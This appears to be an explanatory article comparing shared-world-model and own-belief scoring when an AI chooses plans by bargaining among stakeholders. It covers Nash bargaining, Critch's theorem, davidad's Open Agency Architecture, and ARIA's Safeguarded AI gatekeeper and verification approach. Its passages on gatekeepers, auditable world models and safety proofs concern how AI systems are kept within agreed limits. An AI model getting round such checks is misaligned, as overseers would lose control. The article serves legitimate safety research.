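# One shared world model or each stakeholder's own beliefs in bargained AI plans

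## How an AI plan is scored for several stakeholders

In some proposals for advanced AI, one system acts for several parties with different goals and chooses a plan by bargaining among them. The parties might be the two owners of a household robot, a group of companies that share a security system, or two governments that would rather build one powerful AI together than race to build their own. The system first has to predict what each candidate plan would do for each party. It can base all of these predictions on one model of the world, or it can base the predictions for each party on that party's own beliefs.

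In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Andrew Critch, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and UC Berkeley, studied how two owners with different goals and beliefs could share a machine. He proved that if the machine's plan is Pareto-optimal, meaning no other plan would be better for one owner without being worse for the other, the machine must judge each owner's interests by that owner's own beliefs. David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed a different approach in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (December 2022), where a "bargaining solver" compares plans for all the parties using a formal world model that they build and check together.

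### The vocabulary

A *stakeholder* is a person, group or state whose interests the plan has to serve, such as each member of a couple who buy a robot to do the housework. Some papers write "principal" or "player" instead. A *policy* is a plan that fixes what the AI does after each possible observation. For example, "take the umbrella if the sky is grey, otherwise leave it" is a policy with two branches, one for each observation. The distinction between a policy and a branch matters for an AI that will run for years, because the stakeholders agree to every branch at the start, before anyone knows which one the AI will follow.

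A *utility function* scores how good each outcome is for one stakeholder, based on their choices between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives this example. Suppose someone likes bananas most and coconuts least, and those fruits are assigned scores of 1 and 0. If she is indifferent between a strawberry and a 70% chance of a banana (otherwise a coconut), a strawberry scores 0.7 for her. The scores therefore measure how strongly she prefers things by the risks she would take to get them. The scale's zero and unit are conventions, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

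A stakeholder's *beliefs* are the probabilities they assign to facts and to the outcomes of plans, such as a commuter's 30% chance that the train will be late. A *world model* is a formal description that gives the probability of each outcome of a plan. A navigation app that attaches a spread of arrival times to each route contains a small one. Beliefs are in a person's head, but other people can inspect a world model and a machine can compute with it.

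The *expected utility* of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If staying dry is worth 1, getting wet is worth 0, and carrying an umbrella subtracts 0.1, then on a day with a 40% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home scores 0.6 and taking it scores 0.9.

A plan is *Pareto-optimal* if no change to it would make one stakeholder better off without making another worse off. Suppose two friends share a pizza, half mushroom and half plain, and each takes some of both. If one hates mushrooms and the other loves them, the split is not Pareto-optimal, because trading mushroom slices for plain ones would please them both. Pareto optimality is a weak test, since a policy that serves one owner and ignores the other can pass it, as Critch points out. No two nations would agree to such a policy, so choosing among the Pareto-optimal plans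 requires another criterion.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The best-known rule for making that choice comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who could gain by cooperating in more than one way and asks what deal they should expect to reach. His answer, the *Nash bargaining solution*, is the feasible plan that maximises

$$(u_A - d_A)(u_B - d_B)$$

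Here $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the plan's expected utilities for stakeholders A and B, and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are what each expects to get without a deal. The pair $(d_A, d_B)$ is the *disagreement point*. Each bracket is one side's gain from cooperating, and only plans that leave neither side worse off than with no deal are eligible.

The score is a product because Nash showed that only the product rule meets all his conditions for a reasonable settlement. These conditions include that the two parties do not settle on a deal if another available deal is better for both, and that they gain equally if their positions are symmetrical. The fair deal must also stay the same when other options are removed.

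We first rescale both utility functions so that failing to reach a deal is worth zero to each side and the available point with the highest product is (1, 1). The bargainers can choose between two deals by tossing a coin with any odds, so the set of available points contains the straight line between any two of its members. No available pair of gains adds up to more than 2, because otherwise some point on the line from (1, 1) to that pair would have a product above 1. The set therefore fits inside a symmetrical square with (1, 1) in the middle of one side. The first two conditions imply that the answer for that square is (1, 1). The third condition makes (1, 1) the answer for the original set too, because that set is the square with some options removed.

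Rescaling B's gains does not change which plan wins, because multiplying them all by ten also multiplies every product by ten. The rule therefore does not require deciding whether a unit of A's satisfaction matters more than a unit of B's, which is a large part of its appeal for people who do not trust each other.

Nash's own example involves no dispute over facts. Bill and Jack can swap belongings but have no money, and both know what each object is worth to each of them. Jack's pen, for instance, is worth 10 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. Of the nine objects, the rule has Bill give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. The total would rise from 17 to 18, but the product would fall to 56, so Bill gives up the ball even though it is worth twice as much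 to him as to Jack.

### From plans to scores

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), an explainer that Dalrymple proofread, describes three steps: generate several policies, calculate the expected utility of each for every stakeholder, then run the bargaining solver. It helps to distinguish two operations in the second step, predicting outcomes and valuing them.

Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, share a reservoir and buy an AI to run the pumps. Ana has an orchard and Ben has a vegetable farm. They both put the chance of a dry summer at 50%.

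The AI first lists policies. Suppose there are three: equal shares of water in every summer, the orchard first in every summer, and equal shares in a wet summer but the orchard first in a dry one. It then predicts the possible harvests under each policy and their probabilities. Next it converts the harvests into utilities for Ana and Ben, using each person's own scale. It does the same for the case where the neighbours fail to agree and each has to rely on a private well.

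| Policy | Ana / Ben, wet summer | Ana / Ben, dry summer | Expected utility, Ana / Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 8 / 8 | 2 / 4 | 5 / 6 |
| Orchard first | 8 / 6 | 6 / 0 | 7 / 3 |
| Equal if wet, orchard first if dry | 8 / 8 | 6 / 0 | 7 / 4 |
| No deal | 5 / 5 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 |

"Orchard first" drops out of the bargain because the third policy is as good for Ana and better for Ben. Equal shares give Ana and Ben gains of 2 and 3 over no deal, a product of 6, while the third policy gives them gains of 4 and 1, a product of 4. Equal shares therefore win, unless the neighbours allow a lottery between policies. A single draw with a three-quarters chance of equal shares and a one-quarter chance of the third policy gives each of them an expected gain of 2.5, which raises the product slightly, to 6.25. Davidad provides for such lotteries, with random numbers from a public source that anyone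 can verify.

Beliefs came in at the second step, with the 50% probability. Suppose Ana changes her mind and thinks a dry summer is 80% likely. Her wishes have not changed, so every utility in the wet and dry columns stays the same. But equal shares are now worth 3.2 to her instead of 5, and the third policy is worth 6.4 instead of 7.

Beliefs also affect the estimate of the disagreement point. Ana's private well is worth less in a dry year, so her no-deal score falls from 3 to 1.8, which changes her gain from every policy on the list. This is a detail in the case of wells, but it may be most of the argument between two governments bargaining over a powerful AI, since the result of no deal could be an arms race and each side will have its own view of who would win. In Dalrymple's plan, stakeholders get two reports before they approve a policy, one on the policy and one on where the world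 is heading under the status quo. The status-quo report is also a forecast, so it depends on somebody's probabilities.

Once each stakeholder's utility for a plan has been calculated, their beliefs are no longer represented separately. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) defines a bargaining problem as a set of utility vectors (lists with one number per stakeholder) plus a disagreement point, and notes that the whole approach assumes the choice among alternatives depends only on those vectors. A low number for Ben could mean that Ben dislikes the plan's intended outcome or doubts that the plan would achieve it. The solver treats both cases the same, so any decision about whose probabilities to use must be made before it runs.

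### One set of probabilities or several

Write $\pi$ for a policy, $o$ for an outcome and $U_i$ for the utility function of stakeholder $i$. *Shared-model scoring* uses one probability distribution $P$, taken from the world model, for everyone:

$$E_P[U_i \mid \pi] = \sum_o P(o \mid \pi)\, U_i(o)$$

*Own-belief scoring* gives each stakeholder a separate distribution $P_i$, made up of that stakeholder's beliefs:

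$$E_{P_i}[U_i \mid \pi] = \sum_o P_i(o \mid \pi)\, U_i(o)$$

The formulas for the two methods differ by one subscript. In the reservoir case, shared-model scoring would use one probability of a dry summer, whatever Ana thinks. Own-belief scoring would use Ana's 80% to score the plan for her and Ben's 50% to score it for him, with a separate estimate for each of what happens without a deal.

If all stakeholders hold the same beliefs and the world model matches them, both designs give every plan the same scores. Every Pareto-optimal plan then maximises a weighted sum of utilities, $w_A U_A + w_B U_B$, with weights that stay fixed however events turn out.

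The economist John Harsanyi proved that second fact in 1955, and it holds as long as lotteries between plans are available. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an argument for the sum that needs almost no algebra. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both hate coconuts. In one gamble, a coin toss gives both of them the fruit they like on heads and a coconut on tails. In a second gamble, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, while Bob gets a strawberry and Ann a coconut on tails. Both gambles give each person a 50% chance of the fruit they like, so a ranking that depends only on how each of them fares must rank the gambles equally. If the outcome where both get coconuts has value zero, then pleasing both is worth exactly as much as pleasing Ann alone plus pleasing Bob alone. Each of those separate values is the person's own utility times a weight.

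The argument requires both of them to think the coin is fair. If Bob expected heads, he would prefer the first gamble, and the step that ranks the two gambles equally would fail.

Fixed weights can fail to single out one plan even when everybody agrees on the facts. In the original table, where both neighbours say 50%, equal shares score 5 and 6 and the third policy scores 7 and 4. With equal weights, both total 11, as does every lottery between them, so choosing one requires the disagreement point. Critch notes more generally that weights can narrow the choice to one flat face of the Pareto boundary, and that some plans on that face may leave a stakeholder worse off than with no deal.

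The classical results assume that the parties to a bargain agree on the probabilities. Nash's gambles, for example, are coin tosses whose odds nobody questions. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, note that Harsanyi's theorem requires a common prior, meaning that the parties assign the same probabilities to the outcomes of every policy before seeing any new evidence. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2001), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, call this assumption "rather restrictive" because everybody wants peace and prosperity, but people have very different views about how to get there. Their reason applies with some force to a jointly owned AI.

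## Scoring every plan in one agreed world model

The Open Agency Architecture, which Dalrymple proposed in December 2022, deals with the missing common prior by having the stakeholders and a group of AI services agree on one world model before anyone bargains. In reply to a reader who found the scheme far too ambitious, he described a small version in which forecasters write shared models that map actions to outcomes, and each member of a broader group of stakeholders decides how much they value each outcome.

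### From a world model to a chosen policy

First, AI systems close to human level, called modellers, turn existing science into a formal description with many layers. Kolly and Segerie mention two million papers, of which only a handful contain crucial information. Humans check the result line by line, much as programmers review each other's code. Some modellers search for sequences of events that the current model allows but that would astonish a human expert, such as water running uphill out of Ana and Ben's reservoir with the pumps off, because these point to a mistake. Software records every edit, who approved it, and where the reviewers have agreed to disagree. Where rival theories survive, the model keeps them all in a credal set, a set of probability distributions used in place of a single one.

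Next, AI services called elicitors help people put their wishes into the language of the model. Ana's wish to keep her orchard might become a condition on soil moisture. The elicitors also look for outcomes that would satisfy a wish as written but that its owner would hate, such as the AI saving the orchard by moving it to a greenhouse in the next county. Most wishes would be limits. In Dalrymple's example, an AI can protect people's hearing by keeping sound below 80 decibels, without deeply understanding music. Because people write their wishes in terms of the model, changing the model can force them to rewrite those wishes, and they can't ask for anything the model can't describe.

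The system then trains many policies in the simulated world, for different weightings of the wishes, by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. A simulator steers the training towards the ways a policy could fail. A model checker, a program that covers every state a system can reach rather than a sample of them, then proves limits on how likely the policy is to violate each wish. Once the bargaining solver has picked a Pareto-optimal policy, or a lottery between several, the stakeholders read their two reports and decide whether to go ahead, by a weighted majority vote or another procedure that a weighted majority prefers. An approved policy runs for a limited period, which Dalrymple thought might be decades.

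Stakeholders can still act on their private beliefs when they vote. If the agreed model puts the chance of a dry summer at 50% and Ana still thinks it is 80%, the solver uses 50%, but she can vote based on her own estimate. A plan therefore has to be good enough both in the model and according to the beliefs of voters who hold most of the voting weight.

It is unclear whether anyone could build such a model. Dalrymple expected it to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. A later reviewer of Kolly and Segerie's explainer found that very implausible, and doubted that the method could certify even a robot factory. Kolly and Segerie note that the mathematics for handling rival theories was so new in 2023 that Vanessa Kosoy, who did much to develop it, claimed that only three people in the world fully understood it. This matters for bargaining because a government cannot check a model that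 none of its experts can read, although software that is easier to use might help.

### A council of experts and a random dictator

In May 2023 Turan, Collins and colleagues, including Dalrymple, published a roadmap that starts much smaller. Their first world model is a council of experts who write down what they think would happen under each policy, using simulations where they exist. Sliders or a series of questions about betting odds turn their opinions into numbers. The group had in mind decisions such as how to divide a funder's grants, spend part of a town's budget, or share out a grid's electricity.

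The system asks each person which features of the decision they care about, turns each answer into something it can measure, and then asks how much weight each feature should get. Fairness, for example, might be measured by the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The roadmap also offers a shortcut, which is to leave out the world model and have people rate the available actions directly. This amounts to scoring plans by each person's own beliefs, because those beliefs are hidden inside the ratings. When Ana rates equal shares of the water, her rating already includes her forecast of the summer.

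The program chooses the group decision by Nash bargaining in two stages. Nash's argument requires every mixture of two deals to be available, but many real options cannot be divided, such as building a bridge. The program therefore first lists the Pareto-optimal decisions. It then searches for the probabilities over them that maximize the product of the expected gains, and uses those probabilities to pick one decision at random. Dalrymple had already written code for the two-person case.

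Dalrymple's code measures gains from a *random dictator* starting point, in which a draw picks one stakeholder to decide alone if there is no deal. In the reservoir example, suppose the chance of a dry summer is 50%. Ben as dictator would choose equal shares, which are worth 5 to Ana and 6 to him. Ana would be happiest with either of the two policies that put the orchard first in a dry summer. Suppose she picks the one that is better for Ben, with equal shares in a wet summer. This "drought policy" is worth 7 to her and 4 to him. A fair draw between the two dictators therefore gives expected utilities of 6 for Ana and 5 for Ben.

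With only those policies available, the neighbours cannot improve on the draw, because any change in the odds helps one at the other's expense. If a shared storage tank that scores 6.5 for Ana and 5.5 for Ben is also available, each can gain 0.5 over the draw. No lottery gives a higher product, so the solver picks the tank.

If the fallback is a random dictator, meaning that one party drawn at random chooses the plan, the parties don't have to agree on a forecast of what would happen without a deal. But this fallback is believable only where some institution, such as a grant committee, can enforce the draw. If talks between two governments collapse, the result is an arms race, and neither government will let the other choose the plan because it won a random draw.

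### Why a safety proof needs an agreed model

The case for a shared model rests mostly on safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a family of methods that aim at a quantitative guarantee, such as a proven limit on the probability of harm. A *guaranteed safe* AI system has a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects; a world model, which describes how the AI affects its surroundings; and a verifier, which provides a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. By the paper's definition, the specification should encode society's limits on risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect of the system that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

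A proof that the pumps will never empty the reservoir applies only to the reservoir in the model. If the real reservoir leaks and the modeled one does not, the orchard can die even though the proof is valid. The paper shows that if the chance that the model is wrong is at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification for $n$ steps in the model will do so in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

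Everyone who relies on the proof therefore has to trust the model. Dalrymple (2024) wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of a research programme he ran for a British government agency, that teams of humans must audit the models because the models serve as the "root of trust" for the whole certification. Nobody needs to trust the AI that finds the proof, because a small human-verified program can check the proof, but no program can similarly check that the model matches the world.

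A shared model also makes the bargain checkable. If a plan scores badly for Ben, his own experts can rerun the calculation, find out whether the cause is his utilities or a forecast of the vegetable harvest, and argue about the forecast if that is the cause. This works only if people can read the model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. At level 1 the model is a trained black-box simulator, which Ben could run but not inspect. At level 3 human experts have fully audited a model of causes and effects, and at level 4 there is a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. The researchers expect a single system to mix levels, with strict models of its own machinery and weaker ones of society. A bargain between governments depends heavily on how people will behave, which is where the models are weakest. Dalrymple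 also warns that even a fully readable model of social outcomes can hide bias in its parameters.

The definition of guaranteed safety allows a single world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them, and the same policy can pass under one of these options and fail under another. Suppose three models put the chance that the reservoir floods the village at 0.1%, 0.5% and 4%, and the specification allows 1%. The policy passes if the parties adopt either of the first two models. It fails if they keep all three as a set and require the guarantee to hold in each. If they give the models weights of 60%, 35% and 5%, the average chance is a little over 0.4% and the policy passes again. The definition leaves the choice of option and weights to whoever builds the system.

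### "Even differing world-models"

Dalrymple's account of his architecture leaves a similar choice open. In the 2022 post, the solver computes every stakeholder's utility against one formal world model (strictly, one credal set). But in an annex to Kolly and Segerie's explainer, he answered a governance question by writing that the system would elicit separate goals "and even differing world-models from multiple stakeholders" and then bargain over the Pareto-optimal policies. He did not explain how the solver would handle differing models.

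Stakeholders' own beliefs could be raw material for the shared world model. Each stakeholder would contribute a model, the modellers would keep the rival models side by side, and the solver would still use the whole collection to score everybody. This fits Kolly and Segerie's remark that the world model would look more like a collection of models than a single one, and the software that records where reviewers agree to disagree. Alternatively, the solver could compute Ana's utilities from her model and Ben's from his, which is own-belief scoring.

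The two readings can produce different bargains. In the reservoir example without the tank and with the private wells as the fallback, suppose Ana puts the chance of a dry summer at 80% and Ben puts it at 50%. If they settle on one shared figure anywhere from 50% to 80%, the solver recommends the same lottery as before, with a 75% chance of equal shares. The odds of drought do not affect the balance between them because this lottery gives each of them an expected gain of 3 over the wells in a wet summer and 2 in a dry one. If the solver uses each neighbour's own figure instead, the promise of priority in a drought is worth 3.2 to Ana, while Ben expects to lose only 2 from it. The chance of equal shares then falls to about 47%.

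If Ana and Ben used different models, the auditors would also have to read both. The verifier would have to prove the policy safe in both, or somebody would have to choose between them. Ana and Ben might express their wishes in different concepts, since each would write in the language of a different model. Ben could check the arithmetic behind Ana's score, but he would have to take her word that she expects a drought.

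### When the AI's own knowledge is the model

Dalrymple's design gives humans the final say on the facts, while other proposals give it to the AI. The best known of these is *coherent extrapolated volition*, proposed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2004. The AI would act on what humanity would want "if we knew more", thought faster and were more the people we wished to be, to the extent that the resulting wishes agree. In Yudkowsky's example, a man wants a diamond that is in box B but guesses that it is in box A. He decides to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to take box B.

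The AI therefore uses its own knowledge to judge what a plan would do for him, and treats his belief about the boxes as a mistake to correct. Likewise, if Ana would drop her 80% figure on learning what the AI knows, the AI would plan as though she had. Yudkowsky also relied on people's wishes converging once they knew more, whereas Dalrymple expects them to conflict and uses a bargaining solver.

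Kosoy's work on AI with several users leaves room for bargaining. In PreDCA, a protocol she sketched in 2022, the AI works out which agents were responsible for it being switched on, infers from their behaviour what they want, and pursues that, using some bargaining rule if there are several of them. Behaviour reveals goals only in combination with beliefs, because someone who carries an umbrella on a dry day may like umbrellas or may expect rain. The AI therefore has to infer each user's prior along with their utility function. As far as the sketch goes, it then plans with the users' utility functions and its own hypotheses about the world, so the users' priors help to identify their goals and have no further role in scoring.

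Both designs score plans in a shared model that stakeholders cannot audit. They are attractive if the AI knows far more than any council of experts, because it would be perverse to give Ana a worse harvest out of respect for her bad forecast. But a stakeholder who thinks the AI is wrong has no document to inspect or dispute.

davidad explicitly does not aim for coherent extrapolated volition. He wants a formal property that limits the worst outcomes and secures a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. He thought that the more ambitious part of Kosoy's theory, in which an AI reasons about itself as part of the physical world, was promising in the long run. For a stopgap system, he expected policies built on it to fail conservative safety tests. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a theory project by Kosoy, now closed, among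 the work that his later programme paid for.

### Safeguarded AI, 2024 to 2026

In March 2024 Dalrymple marked the 2022 post as largely outdated and referred readers to Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme he was running at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Its central idea was the *gatekeeper*, an AI that works out the real-world consequences of what another AI proposes to do and keeps that AI within limits that people have agreed. The planned demonstrations were modest compared with modelling the whole world, and included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and planning clinical trials.

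The long-term aim was still a deal among the main players in AI. Dalrymple modelled their choice as a game that depends on how many years the safe route would take and how much of the economic value of unconstrained AI it would deliver along the way. He estimated the currently perceived figures at 30 years and 3%. He hoped a successful programme would move them to 13 years and 6%, where cooperation would become rational, and he estimated that the actual figures after such a programme would be 10 years and 20%. So the players would have to reach similar beliefs about whether the approach was worth pursuing before they had a shared model to consult.

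ARIA then sought people to work on the bargaining. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams from economics, law and the social and political sciences. One of its open problems was to find "quantitative bargaining solutions" for irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances and preferences. The list omits differences in beliefs about facts, which makes sense if the world model has settled the facts before the bargaining begins. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists the six winning teams, whose subjects include AI that follows the law, public deliberation over AI specifications, and ways to verify safety without exposing private data. Markus Brill's team took on the problem of aggregating people's safety preferences.

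By November 2025 AI had improved faster than Dalrymple had planned for. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that the agency had dropped its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team for the gatekeeper workflow because he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary skills by default. The cancelled work would have included training the policies. ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source tools for writing formal models and checking proofs.

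The revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026 gives a second reason for the change. Nora Ammann, now the programme's director, writes that a timely international consensus on the gatekeeper approach has become less likely, and the programme has turned to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. It still seeks bargaining solutions for aggregating preferences, now including cases with incomplete information about people's preferences and attitudes to risk.

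Ammann also observes that a proof is useful only to parties who will act on it, and that a party who did not produce it needs good reason to trust it. For climate, epidemics or the economy, where the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain, her thesis suggests that verification may have to check for consistency instead of correctness. Governments would most need a shared forecast on these subjects, but they could not use a consistency check to choose between two coherent forecasts.

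In September 2026, Brill's team followed with *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy et al., 2026), a study of which options a society should consent to, with the final choice among them left to a later stage. Each voter gives every option a utility and marks the ones she finds acceptable. The researchers wanted rules that reject an option if it has too little support, disproportionately harms a minority, or is clearly worse than another option.

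Their rule for minorities, the *disapproval veto core*, lets a group block an option that all its members find unacceptable and rank low enough, where how low depends on the group's size. With ten options, 30% of the voters can block an unacceptable one if they all prefer the same eight others to it. If they agree on everything, they can therefore keep out their two worst options, whatever the majority wants. The researchers tested a range of rules on five datasets covering elections, ethical evaluations of AI and moral dilemmas. On every dataset, the rules that can break one of the principles in theory also broke it in practice.

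This kind of veto suits a gatekeeper, which has to identify what is off limits more than it has to find the best plan. But the voters rate the options directly, and the formal model doesn't represent probabilities separately, so each voter's beliefs affect the decision without being examined, as they would with the roadmap's shortcut.

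## Scoring each plan under each stakeholder's own beliefs

Critch's design also takes every stakeholder's forecasts into account, but it represents them explicitly as probabilities instead of leaving them implicit in ratings. This makes it possible to prove how a jointly owned machine must use them.

### Two owners, one machine

Critch's machine runs for a fixed number of steps. At each step it gets a reading from its sensors and takes an action. Each of its two owners has a complete model of this process: the states the world can be in, the chance that each action turns one state into another, the chance of each sensor reading in each state, and a utility for every possible history of the world. Computer scientists call such a model a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, "partially observable" because the machine gets only the sensor readings and has to infer the state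 from them.

The two pictures must have the same actions, possible readings and number of steps. Everything else can differ, even the list of states. Ana could describe the reservoir by soil moisture and Ben by rainfall, as long as both could say how likely each reading of the water gauge is.

The owners know each other's beliefs and the policy they are choosing, and they still disagree about the facts. The machine remembers everything it has seen and done, and it can choose at random between whole policies before it starts. The owners look for a Pareto-optimal policy, and Critch has each owner judge policies by their own expectations. A change therefore counts as an improvement for Alice if she expects to gain from it, whether or not she is right. The theorem depends on this choice, so anyone who thinks that gains based on mistaken beliefs should not count can reject it here.

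### A coin nobody can see

The proof is short. Critch called it easy linear algebra in a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research.

Plot every policy as a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, each calculated from that person's own beliefs. Because the machine can draw lots between policies, the points fill a polygon with no dents. At any Pareto-optimal point, one can lay a ruler against the polygon's outer edge so that it touches the point without cutting into the shape. The slope of the ruler gives two weights, $w_A$ and $w_B$, and the point maximises

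$$w_A\,E_{P_A}[U_A \mid \pi] + w_B\,E_{P_B}[U_B \mid \pi]$$

The reverse also holds if both weights are above zero. If Bob's weight is zero, a policy can maximise the sum while passing up chances to help him that would leave no one else worse off.

The sum above is also the expected utility of a policy for a single decision-maker who is unsure whether Alice or Bob is right. With probability $w_A$, the world works as Alice believes and her utility is the correct measure of success. Otherwise, the world works as Bob believes and his utility is the correct measure. So a policy that is Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob is also the best policy for this decision-maker.

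At each step, that single decision-maker's best action is the one with the highest expected utility given what has happened so far, and histories that did not happen don't affect the choice. The readings are also evidence about the coin. If Alice gave them a higher probability than Bob did, Bayes' rule raises the probability of heads. Heads means both that Alice's beliefs are true and that the decision-maker should pursue her utility, so her utility gains weight along with her beliefs.

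Write $h$ for the machine's history so far, made up of its readings $o$ and its past actions $a$. At every step, a Pareto-optimal machine picks the action $\alpha$, or a lottery over actions, that maximises

$$w_A\,P_A(o \mid \mathrm{do}(a))\,E_{P_A}[U_A \mid h, \alpha] \;+\; w_B\,P_B(o \mid \mathrm{do}(a))\,E_{P_B}[U_B \mid h, \alpha]$$

The "do" means that the formula takes the machine's past actions as given, so each owner's weight depends on how well they predicted the readings that followed, not on how well they predicted the actions.

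The machine updates Alice's and Bob's beliefs on what it has seen and estimates each person's utility from that person's updated beliefs. It then multiplies each person's starting weight by the probability of the readings so far under that person's initial beliefs. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, these two probabilities are always equal and cancel out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed weights.

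The AI theorist Abram Demski reached the same result from statistics in *Complete Class* (2018). In a simple setting, if a decision rule cannot be improved in one possible world without doing worse in another, it is the best rule for some set of probabilities over the worlds. Replacing the worlds with people turns those probabilities into weights on the people, which gives a result close to Harsanyi's theorem. Critch's theorem follows if each person also has their own predictions of what the machine will observe.

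### Red to Alice, green to Bob

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. The robot's camera will show the cake with a red or a green tint. Alice thinks the chance of red is 90%, while Bob thinks it is 10%. Neither of them cares about the colour.

Suppose the robot gives Alice the whole cake if the reading is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice and Bob each expect 90% of 30, which is 27. Splitting the cake is worth only 20 to each, so both prefer this policy, even though it will leave one of them with nothing.

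If a robot starts with equal weights and follows the theorem, then after a red reading it multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so the weights become 9 to 1 in Alice's favour.

| Choice after a red reading | Utility, Alice / Bob | Score with equal weights | Score with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 30 / 0 | 15 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 / 20 | 20 | 20 |
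| Whole cake to Bob | 0 / 30 | 15 | 3 |

No pair of fixed weights can produce this policy. If Alice's weight is $r$ and Bob's is $1-r$, giving Alice the whole cake scores $30r$, splitting it scores 20, and giving Bob the whole cake scores $30(1-r)$. The robot therefore always gives Alice the cake if $r$ is above two-thirds, always gives it to Bob if $r$ is below one-third, and always splits it in between. At exactly two-thirds, splitting and giving Alice everything tie, so the robot could let the colour decide. But Bob would then get at most half a cake, worth 20 to him, and Alice is in the same position at one-third. Every fixed-weight policy therefore leaves at least one of them with 20 or less, while the bet would have given them 27 each.

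The example depends on half a cake being worth more than half of 30. If it were worth exactly 15, all three choices would tie at equal weights, and the robot could follow the bet by using the colour to break the tie. Alice and Bob must also disagree enough to make the bet worthwhile. If Alice gave red a 60% chance and Bob gave it 40%, each would expect only 18 from the bet, and the robot would split the cake whatever colour it saw.

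Critch and Russell compare the policy to a $100 bet on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither bettor's important decisions depend on the year, but the person holding the money needs to know it to decide whom to pay.

The reservoir example works the same way. Ana puts the chance of a dry summer at 80% and Ben puts it at 50%, so in a dry summer the machine multiplies her weight by 0.8 and his by 0.5. Putting the orchard first in a dry summer raises Ana's utility by 4 units and lowers Ben's by 4, so the machine does this if Ana's starting weight is more than five-eighths of Ben's. If they shared a forecast, her weight would have to be greater than his. She needs less weight here because she thinks a dry summer is more likely than he does.

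But this works against Ana if she is wrong. Suppose the AI runs the pumps for ten summers, five of them dry, and both neighbours stick to their figures. Each dry summer multiplies the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's by 1.6, and each wet one multiplies it by 0.4. After ten summers the ratio is about a ninth of its starting value.

### How fast the weights move

Even a small disagreement can shift control a long way if the machine keeps observing. Suppose Alice expects 60% of readings to be red, Bob expects 50%, and Alice is right. A red reading multiplies the ratio of her weight to his by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. A green one multiplies it by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio therefore rises on average by

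$$0.6 \ln 1.2 + 0.4 \ln 0.8 \approx 0.0201$$

per reading. To go from equal weights to 10 to 1, it has to rise by $\ln 10$, about 2.303, which takes some 114 readings. At one reading a day that is less than four months, and at one reading a second it is less than two minutes. If Alice expected 90% red and was right, while Bob stayed at 50%, six or seven readings would be enough on average.

These are averages, and luck matters a good deal when disagreements are small. In about one run in eight, Bob would still have the larger weight after 114 readings even though Alice's forecast was correct.

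Economists knew a version of this result before Critch. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that when people with different beliefs share consumption over time in a Pareto-optimal way, only their beliefs and patience determine who still has anything to consume in the long run. Filan asked Critch why nobody had proved his theorem before 2017, and Critch guessed that researchers who study beliefs had rarely worked with those who study long sequences of decisions. Blume and Easley had already combined the two subjects, although for dividing goods rather than for a machine that can take any kind of action.

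QuantEcon's online lecture *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* works through their model with code. Two people share a fixed income, and the weight on each person equals the probability that an outside observer, learning by Bayes' rule, would give to that person's model of the world. This is Critch's hidden coin in another setting. The person whose model is closer to the truth ends up with all the income, even if both models are wrong. In one simulation, a fair coin decided each period which person's model would generate the next event, so neither model was right. After 100 periods, the person with the closer model was consuming 92% of the income on average. If the two models differ but are equally far from the truth, the shares never settle, and each person swings between having almost all the income and almost none.

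### A robot on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built and tested a simple robot of this kind, which moves on a grid representing a frozen lake. One stakeholder, the optimist, wants the robot to reach goal 1 and believes that every move goes in the chosen direction. The other, the pessimist, wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice makes one move in five go wrong.

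The researchers first ran it on a lake with no slips. The robot set off towards goal 2. Each successful move was more likely under the optimist's beliefs than under the pessimist's, so after eight successes the optimist's weight relative to the pessimist's had grown about sixfold ($1/0.8^8$). By the ninth frame the robot had turned round and was heading for goal 1.

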